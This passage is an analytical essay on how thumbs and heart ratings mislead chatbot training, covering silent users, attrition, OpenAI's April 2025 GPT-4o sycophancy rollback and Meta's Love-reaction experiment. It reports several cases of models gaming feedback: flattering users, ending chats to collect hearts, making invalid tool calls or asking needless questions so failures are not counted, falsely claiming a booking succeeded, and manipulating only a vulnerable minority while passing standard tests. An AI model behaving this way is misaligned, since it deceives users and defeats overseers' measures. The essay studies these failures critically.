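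Many of the complaints Google's programmers had about Cider Chat never appeared in its thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each prompt that followed one of the chatbot's answers, reasoning that a prompt such as "this doesn't work" expresses dissatisfaction with the previous answer. About 7% of all prompts were negative and 1% were positive. People have more practical reason to complain in a prompt than to give praise, because a complaint may get them a better answer. The classifier matched the researchers' own labels in 75% of the cases they checked, and in 85% of the negative ones.

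Those percentages come to about 2,900 prompts that expressed some feeling. Programmers also rated the answer before the prompt in only 32 of those cases, or about 1%. The rating and the prompt tended to agree in those 32 cases, which suggests that the ratings people do leave reflect how they feel. The published results don't separate thumbs-ups from thumbs-downs, so we can't tell whether the programmers who rated were happier than those who didn't. But the results do show that a silent user may have a strong opinion and may even have typed it into the chat.

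These studies don't settle whether silent users of today's chatbots are more or less satisfied than those who rate. A company could be wrong to assume that its silent users are either unhappy or content.

### People who leave

Someone who stops using a chatbot can't rate it any more. This second bias makes the remaining users look more satisfied, regardless of their rating habits.

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, worked out the size of this effect for a voice assistant on smartphones. They suppose that a share s of users were satisfied in one period, and that dissatisfied users are less likely to return in the next by an amount d. If new or returning users replace those who leave and are satisfied at the original rate s, the measured satisfaction in the next period is too high by about

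s × (1 − s) × d / (1 − d × (1 − s)).

This is the earlier formula, with the chance of clicking replaced by the chance that a user is still active. The numerator is the covariance between staying and being satisfied. If 60% of users are satisfied, and satisfied users are 30 percentage points more likely to return than dissatisfied ones, the bias is about 8 points, and a survey of active users would put satisfaction at 68%.

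The 30-point gap is an assumption, and Xiu and colleagues measured much smaller effects. They took one request from each of about 14,000 users in August 2021 and had reviewers judge whether the assistant's response was helpful. They then compared how soon people used the assistant again, adjusting for factors such as device, type of request and the user's previous activity. The effect was largest after about a day, when an unhelpful response reduced the chance of returning by 3.2 percentage points, and it was insignificant after about a week. Putting 3.2 points into the formula raises the measured satisfaction from 60% to just under 61%.

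However, people rarely abandon an assistant because of one failed weather request. A user whose requests fail every day has far more reason to leave. In a second study, Xiu and colleagues examined how 5,000 users phrased their requests over six months. In the first month, newcomers' wording was 30% harder to predict than that of established users. The difference then shrank as some newcomers learned to make simpler requests and others left. Those who left early had used more unusual language than those who stayed, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on the less predictable requests.

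That pattern matters more for chatbots than the one-point error does. The people who remain include those whose needs the product already met and those who have lowered their expectations. They can rate honestly, and their ratings may still contain nothing about what the people who left wanted. If a chatbot is bad at contract law, lawyers will stop asking it about contracts, and the ratings will contain few complaints about contract law.

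Satisfaction can also appear to recover after a bad update because dissatisfied users quit. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied after the update, and half of the other 200 quit. The share of remaining users who are satisfied rises from 80% to 89%, even though the answers haven't improved.

Chatbots could lose dissatisfied users faster than a phone's built-in assistant, since users can easily open a competing chatbot in their browser. But Nam and colleagues found that Google programmers with more negative sentiment in one four-week period were only slightly less likely to use Cider Chat in the next (a correlation of 0.15). These programmers may have had fewer alternatives at work, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the public behaves.

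### Rating habits in different countries

People in different countries may differ in how often they leave ratings or how readily they give bad ones. Park and colleagues found a hint of the first difference in Samsung's live chat. Most customers were in the United States, but thousands wrote from other countries, including India, Canada and the United Kingdom. Customers in those countries were significantly less likely to answer the survey, although the satisfaction scores were similar.

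Culture isn't the only possible explanation. The service supported products sold in the United States, so someone who contacted it from India was not a typical Indian customer. Canadians also answered less often, and Canada's culture isn't obviously very different from that of the United States.

Even if two groups give similar scores now, a difference in their response rates can distort the average later. If Indian users rate a tenth as often as American users, each Indian conversation has a tenth of the weight in the ratings. This doesn't affect the average while both groups are equally satisfied, but it does once an update suits one group better, as the warmer chatbot suited people who wanted company.

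Ratings would also mislead if dissatisfied users were more ready to complain in some countries than in others. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 70% of users in each of two countries, and 1% of satisfied users in each click a rating. Among dissatisfied users, 0.5% click in the first country and 3% in the second. The positivity rates will be 82% and 44%, as in the first table, and a company comparing them would conclude that the second country was getting much worse answers. If it trained on the ratings without correcting for this difference, it could also push the model away from answers in the second country's language that were as good as the answers it rewarded elsewhere.

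## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Together, the two explanations make it likely that the ratings contributed to the flattery, but they don't show how much.

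### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, users posted conversations in which the model praised almost anything. Fortune quotes one in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model answered that it "has potential". That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

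The answer about the cafe is harmless, but the answer to the self-declared prophet could be dangerous if the user was serious. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

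The version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an update from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

### The stated cause

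OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs ratings, changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

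OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them in one model, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. But changes that are harmless alone can combine badly. Suppose a company's primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points out of 10 and a flattering answer 6, while a thumbs signal gives the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 8. If the company gives the thumbs signal 30% of the weight, the candid answer still wins, 7.1 to 6.6. Now suppose the company also improves the model's memory. The model can then flatter people about things they care about, which raises the flattering answer's thumbs score from 8 to 10, and the flattering answer wins, 7.2 to 7.1.

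| Changes made | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Memory only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Thumbs signal only | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Both | 7.1 | 7.2 |

Training would favour candour in the first three rows and flattery in the last. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

The example also shows why it is hard to say how much the ratings were to blame. The usual test is an ablation, which means retraining the model with one change left out. In the example, leaving out either change would fix the problem, so either could be called the cause. OpenAI published no ablations, no weights for its signals, and no measure of how often the model flattered people before and after the update. It called its explanation an "early assessment". Meta, by contrast, has published measurements of what happened when it trained a model on users' Love reactions.

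Other accounts emphasise different causes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, a firmer conclusion than the one in the company's own account. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. It also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The speed of Sunday's fix fits McLaughlin's explanation but doesn't prove it, because new instructions can also suppress behaviour that came from training.

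GG's sycophancy is another reason not to blame everything on the thumbs signal, which OpenAI says it introduced with the April update. Users' approval had already shaped GPT-4o in another way. A *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), describes a method that OpenAI internally called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Some employees warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe. If most people prefer the more flattering of two answers, a model trained on their choices learns to flatter. Most plausibly, the thumbs signal worsened a problem that GPT-4o already had.

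### Why the tests before release didn't catch it

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and some of its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The results of the tests OpenAI did run, including some of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.

The company then tested a handful of candidate updates on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. HH became the April update.

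This A/B test could not be an independent check, because OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to judge it. If training on thumbs ratings teaches a model to flatter, and users give flattery thumbs-ups, the model will do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. Fresh ratings from new users would expose a model that had learned the quirks of a few particular raters, but not a fault that users in general enjoy. Choosing the most popular of several candidates makes the problem worse, because the one that flatters most has an advantage.

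The return visits include those of silent users, so if HH had pleased only people who rate answers and annoyed everyone else, daily use would probably have fallen. It rose, so a difference between rating users and silent users can't easily explain the failure. It seems more likely that many people, including some who never rated anything, responded well to answers that were bad for them or for others. The average could still hide a large group who disliked HH but kept using ChatGPT out of habit or need.

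OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model before release. A member of its Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team thought HH felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's explanation suggests.

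OpenAI released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that models often seem strange during development, that the problem is hard to identify, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. If a company delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy, it would release very few models.

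But a vague doubt can be better evidence than a precise score. Suppose that 10% of candidate updates are too sycophantic, and that these win A/B tests as often as good updates do. The chance that a winning update is too sycophantic is then still 10%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the good ones, their unease about a winner raises that chance to 25%. For a product with 500 million users, that seems high enough to justify a short delay to find out what is bothering the testers.

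### Who complained

The people who got the update withdrawn were no more representative than the people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal users". They posted on X, Reddit and OpenAI's forum, where one user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* called the flattery "manipulation" and said the company's explanation avoided the main issue. People who post there probably use chatbots more than most people do and are more likely to notice when a model changes.

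OpenAI says it monitored usage and user feedback during the two days after the release. It has not said whether thumbs ratings fell, or how many of the 500 million users objected. Most users may have liked the update or noticed nothing.

The A/B testers may have differed from the people who complained, but people may also have reacted differently once they saw other users' conversations. A user who is told their idea is brilliant may be pleased until they see screenshots of the chatbot saying the same about a plan for a soggy cereal cafe. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so they are less likely to learn how freely the chatbot gives praise. If this is part of the explanation, even a perfectly representative set of ratings would have missed the problem.

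Praise from users had been an early warning sign. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. If those people had rated the chatbot instead of writing, many would presumably have clicked thumbs-up, and the company would have recorded a success.

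OpenAI was right to withdraw the update, regardless of how many people complained. A chatbot shouldn't encourage someone to believe they are God, even if that person and most other users would rate the answer highly. The answer could harm that person or the people around them, and a thumbs rating doesn't measure that harm.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

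There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to discourage it during training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

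Those last two figures are more informative than any positivity rate because they come from a random sample of answers, including ones nobody rated, and aren't affected by whether users enjoyed the flattery. They still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, and the company published only the relative fall, not how common the behaviour had been. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what scores well, just as HH learned what users like.

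Outside checks can go out of date quickly, because a good result for one month's version of a model may not apply to the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. It tested the same model service for developers twice, two months apart, and found that the service's behaviour had completely reversed.

OpenAI has since added tests for problems that a single answer may not reveal. In October 2025, it introduced an evaluation for emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company tested GPT-5.5 by simulating users in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and checked every answer for violations instead of just the last. Testing whole conversations comes closer to the experience of someone who talks to a chatbot for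 hours than rating one answer does.

The same card describes a sensible use of user feedback. OpenAI took conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and checked whether GPT-5.5 did better on similar material. Its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. The company says these conversations are not a representative sample, but they don't need to be for this purpose, since a false claim about a drug dose, for example, is false no matter who reports it. The test does miss errors that users don't notice.

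The volunteer testers are a weaker remedy. OpenAI said it would invite users "interested in giving us direct feedback", so this group would also be self-selected. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which is an advantage over a thumbs-down, and they might include the sort of people who complained in April. But their feedback would reveal little about how a model affects a lonely person who has never heard of the programme. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. They may be very good at finding faults, but they can't represent hundreds of millions of users.

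Outsiders have little chance of checking the promise to block launches over bad behaviour, since a company needn't announce a model it holds back. The *Journal* reports that executives overruled staff again in December 2025, when some employees asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 and OpenAI released it on schedule. Nothing in the report suggests that these employees were worried about sycophancy, so this isn't a clear breach of the promise.

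### Long-term satisfaction

OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction matters most for thumbs ratings, but there is little evidence that the company kept it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not describe the new measures or say how much weight they have.

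The post does say that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people also returned more often to HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw. Return visits cover a longer period than a click, but they don't show whether a user got help or has come to depend on being praised.

Commercial pressure to raise those numbers continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

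In early December, Altman sent staff a memo asking them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The *Journal* report, as reposted by Low, says that these signals include one-click feedback. Altman gave the example of reaching the top of LM Arena, a public website where another group of volunteers compares answers from two models and picks the better one. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for more use. The quoted parts of the memo don't show this, and better use of a signal could mean correcting its biases. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

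OpenAI seems to have added a check on users' approval while keeping approval as a goal. That may be reasonable, since a chatbot has to be liked by someone to be of any help. But OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives each, so outsiders can't tell whether the check is strong enough.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" and immediately removed access to GPT-4o. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the response the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Many users found GPT-5 cold. One wrote on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

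These users wanted the versions of GPT-4o from before or after the April update, not the update itself. Those versions flattered people less than the update did, but more than GPT-5. Still, within four months vocal users had complained first that ChatGPT was too warm and then that it was too cold, and OpenAI gave in both times.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. The true number could be several times higher, because Fortune's estimate is based on 100 million daily users, and OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly users.

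The 0.1% figure also understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, who had to select it over the default. Free users who missed it could not use it, so their preference did not show up in the usage figures.

Some campaigners wanted OpenAI to publish the model so that others could run it. In *999*, a petition update posted three days before the retirement, Damore (2026) described GPT-4o as a lifeline for neurodivergent users and promised replacements that people could run themselves. Damore wrote, "What they called 'too emotional,' we call scaffolding." This is a campaigner's own account, and it doesn't show how many neurodivergent users agreed. But it is a considered opinion from someone with long experience of the model, so it is harder to dismiss than a thumbs-up for a pleasant answer. People's attachment to a chatbot doesn't by itself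 show whether they will later regret it.

Average ratings can miss how a change affects a small group of users, whether it helps or hurts them. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An A/B test with 10,000 users per version would include about seven people from the first group and 15 from the second. Even if a new version seriously harmed all of them and left them dissatisfied, the share of satisfied users would fall by only about a fifth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of them died. The extent to which the chatbot caused these crises is disputed, but a company looking only at average approval would not have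 found them.

OpenAI has responded to the disagreement over warmth by letting users choose. In its first post about the April update, it wrote that, with 500 million users, a single default "can't capture every preference", and it later added personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This works well for differences in taste, because users can pick a blunt assistant or a companion, but it helps much less when a user chooses the friendly version because it agrees with their delusions.

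## What does a model learn when it is trained to win users' approval?

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of the company's chatbot in the same way, except that they gave users' approval no weight in the first, a little in the second and more in the third. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o has no such comparison. When they tried all three versions on the public, users left more hearts as the weight on approval increased, but the answers scored lower for helpfulness.

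### A model that predicts hearts

Approval here meant a Love reaction, or heart, and the experiment had four steps.

1. Han and colleagues collected a million answers from real conversations. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart, so they deliberately oversampled those until they made up 100,000 of the million, or 10%.
2. They labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't.
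3. They trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the label from the answer, the user's prompt and up to ten earlier turns of conversation.
4. They trained a larger model using P[Love] and two reward models built on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the "baseline" version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

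The oversampling does little harm. It multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so P[Love]'s predictions are far too high as probabilities. But the factor is the same for every answer, so the order of the answers doesn't change, and the training needed only the order to pick the best of four answers to each prompt.

P[Love] predicted Love reactions well. Given one answer with a Love reaction and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in A/B tests.

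Han and colleagues also tested whether verdicts on single answers can replace comparisons. They took a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between two answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs. This is encouraging for thumbs ratings, which also judge one answer at a time. But annotators had judged every answer in this test, whereas most of the zeros in the Love data mean only that the user gave no feedback.

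### Counting silence as a no

About 900,000 of the million answers had the label 0, meaning that they received no heart. Some had annoyed the reader, while others had delighted someone who then closed the app. Giving both the same label assumes that each reader considered leaving a heart and decided against it. If half of the answers without hearts were satisfactory, 450,000 good answers had the same label as the bad ones, more than four times the number of answers with hearts.

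If only pleased users leave hearts, the reward model is learning a product of two things:

P(heart) = P(user is pleased) × P(a pleased user leaves a heart).

Suppose a correct answer about tax pleases 90% of readers, and one in 5,000 of those readers leaves a heart. A warm goodbye pleases 60%, and one in 100 of those readers leaves a heart. The probability of a heart is then 0.018% for the tax answer and 0.6% for the goodbye, so the goodbye scores about 33 times higher, although fewer people liked it.

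Training limits this damage by comparing answers to the same prompt. The tax answer is compared with other tax answers, not with goodbyes. If pleased users are equally likely to leave a heart on any of them, that likelihood cancels out and training favors the most pleasing answer. It doesn't cancel out when the wording of an answer affects people's urge to react. Adding an affectionate sign-off to the tax answer may earn extra hearts without pleasing anyone more.

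An alternative to counting silence as disapproval is to leave silent users out. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) inferred satisfaction from users' follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. The researchers reclassified some neutral messages as positive because they were close to praise on the same topic, and dropped the rest instead of scoring them 0. The resulting reward model did about as well as conventional ones on several standard tests, so training doesn't require treating silence as a negative rating. But the data still represents only people who react.

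Leaving cases out of training can also create a loophole. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of DS, a site with courses on AI, dates to March 2026. Cursor makes a code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it. Composer uses tools to do things like read files, and Cursor at first discarded any case in which it made an invalid tool request. Composer then began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded cases did not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

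### What changed in Meta's chatbot

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

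The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

The aggressive version also ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues trace this to the training data, where people often left a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. They call this behavior reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

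But the goodbyes account for very little of the 28% rise. If messages with "bye" earn twice the usual number of hearts, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise total hearts by about 2%. Most of the rise probably came from the change in tone, which is much harder to classify as a hack or an improvement, since someone who opens Meta AI for company may be right to prefer the cheerful version.

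I would worry more that both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A question such as "How long have you had the pain?" rarely gets a heart, even when it is the most useful reply to a vague medical query.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% into 2% without changing the predicted choices. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer over its answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap of 0.07 means about 52%. Helpfulness therefore fell modestly, at least as measured by a reward model trained on annotators' choices.

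### How much the A/B test proves

Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in Love reactions was roughly 1 to 19% for the moderate version and 19 to 37% for the aggressive one.

These intervals are probably too narrow. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user sends many prompts, and someone who leaves one heart is more likely to leave another. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's reactions. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of just 0.02 would raise the variance by 18%, and the moderate result would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive result would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large.

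Even if the 28% increase is reliable, it means only that 0.128% of messages got a heart instead of 0.1%, or 280 more in a million. Hearts don't measure whether the other 99.87% were better, worse or the same. If the exclamation marks had irritated one reader in twenty, the count of hearts would not show it.

The rate is also per message, so it depends on how long conversations are. If users give ten hearts across a thousand conversations of ten messages each, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot says goodbye early and the conversations shrink to eight messages each, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.125%, a rise of 25%.

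Users may also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its A/B test results by drawing out prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better. A warmer chatbot might attract more of the personal conversations in which people leave hearts. This can't fully explain Meta's result, since the rate of Love reactions also rose within those kinds of conversation.

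### Refusals and facts

People rarely love a refusal, and P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering these examples out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left them in and relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias. Safety violations were more than a percentage point higher in both versions trained with P[Love]. They did not rise further with a larger weight on P[Love], so it's unclear how much of the increase is due to it.

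Peng and colleagues had more success by correcting the labels. They used a language model to find complaints about refusals that had been justified, and changed about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. This correction raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model scored the proper refusal above the alternative from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, accuracy on prompts that deserved an answer fell from 97% to 72%. The correction was still worthwhile overall, and changing only 0.3% of the labels had a surprisingly large effect. It also means deciding that some users' disapproval should not count, which is reasonable when they are angry at not getting something dangerous.

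False statements are a harder problem because users often don't know they are false. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when users can't see whether the work was done. Each night, he trained small models on the day's attempts that seemed successful from simulated users' reactions. In a shopping task, the user knew how the purchase had turned out. For two weeks, careful reading of the reactions kept four of five models close to one trained on the true outcomes, but the benefit later faded. In a customer-service task, the customer saw only the conversation, and 80% of the attempts chosen for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

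Kongsilp's system treated silence as unclear and learned nothing from it, so miscounted silence can't explain that result. The system also read the customers correctly. They were thankful, but they didn't know that the job hadn't been done.

### Behaving badly towards a few

Meta's experiment measured averages, which can hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times.

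In one scenario, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for something harmful and rewarded the model for giving it, so the model learned to encourage them.

A model can be expected to learn bad behaviour if every user rewards it, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users in the second scenario reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to use information about users to distinguish the two groups, and behaved badly only towards the 2%. This strategy earns the most reward, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other.

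Such a model is hard to detect. It scored no differently on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety data during training did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up to three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model replaced the lie with the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking.

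The study's main weakness is that all the ratings came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues instructed these users how to react, so the 2% is an assumption about how many people reward harmful answers. They argue that the ratings are plausible for at least some minorities of users but admit that one of their scenarios is unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards, and a company would normally combine approval with other reward signals, as Meta did. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users, but it can't show how often that happens in real products.

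The problem could be worse if the vulnerable 2% of users rate answers more often than everyone else. If they rated ten times as often, they would provide about 17% of the ratings.

### Training on live users in 2026

Meta itself has become more cautious about thumbs, at least for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained a model to predict thumbs-ups on the characters' messages. In a small study its scores agreed well with those of a reward model built on annotators' choices. They nevertheless concluded that it was unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

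- Users tend to skip the thumbs when a character asks a clarifying question and click once they get a concrete answer, so the model favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often click at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer.
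- The model gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Two of these match what happened with hearts. Nie and colleagues instead took their main reward from annotators' comparisons and used predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score for choosing which candidate answers to train on. Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. That doesn't prove that annotators are the better guide to what users want, because more engagement isn't the same as more satisfaction and the tests included no version trained directly on thumbs.

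Cursor's results are more favourable to live feedback. Jackson and colleagues report that training on users' responses made Composer's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.1% less common. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. But whether an edit survives is a better signal than a heart, because it covers programmers who never rate anything and because programmers have usually had a chance to find out whether the code works.

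Cursor's model, Composer, still learned to game its reward. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Meta's reward had the opposite effect and halved the number of questions its model asked. Neither Meta's reward nor Cursor's original one measured whether a question was needed.

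Another approach is to combine many signals, as Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do next, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or coming back within a certain number of days, and combined 26 of them into one score. In simulated conversations, rewarding agreement alone raised predicted return visits 95% as much as rewarding the combined score did. But users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less, not feeling better. Rewarding the combined score avoided this problem, and in a live A/B test, a model trained on that score increased both return visits and signs of therapeutic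 progress.

How strongly a company optimizes for the score also matters. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model directly on the same combined score by reinforcement learning, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without saying much more. Training it on pairs of its own high-scoring and low-scoring replies achieved a similar score in about a seventeenth of the computing time. Choosing among answers that a model already gives is probably safer, because it limits how strange the chosen answers can be. But Meta's aggressive version also learned from the best of four answers, and it still picked up the habit of saying goodbye for no reason.

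## Does approval in the moment match what people want later?

People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. Suppose a user who has quarrelled with their sister shows a chatbot an angry message, and the chatbot praises it and makes it sharper. The user clicks thumbs-up. That click may be a poor guide to four other things:

- **Satisfaction once the consequences are known.** The sister stops speaking to them, and they wish the chatbot had warned them.
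- **Preference after reflection.** They reread the message the next morning, before sending it, and find it cruel. They have learned nothing new, but they are calmer.
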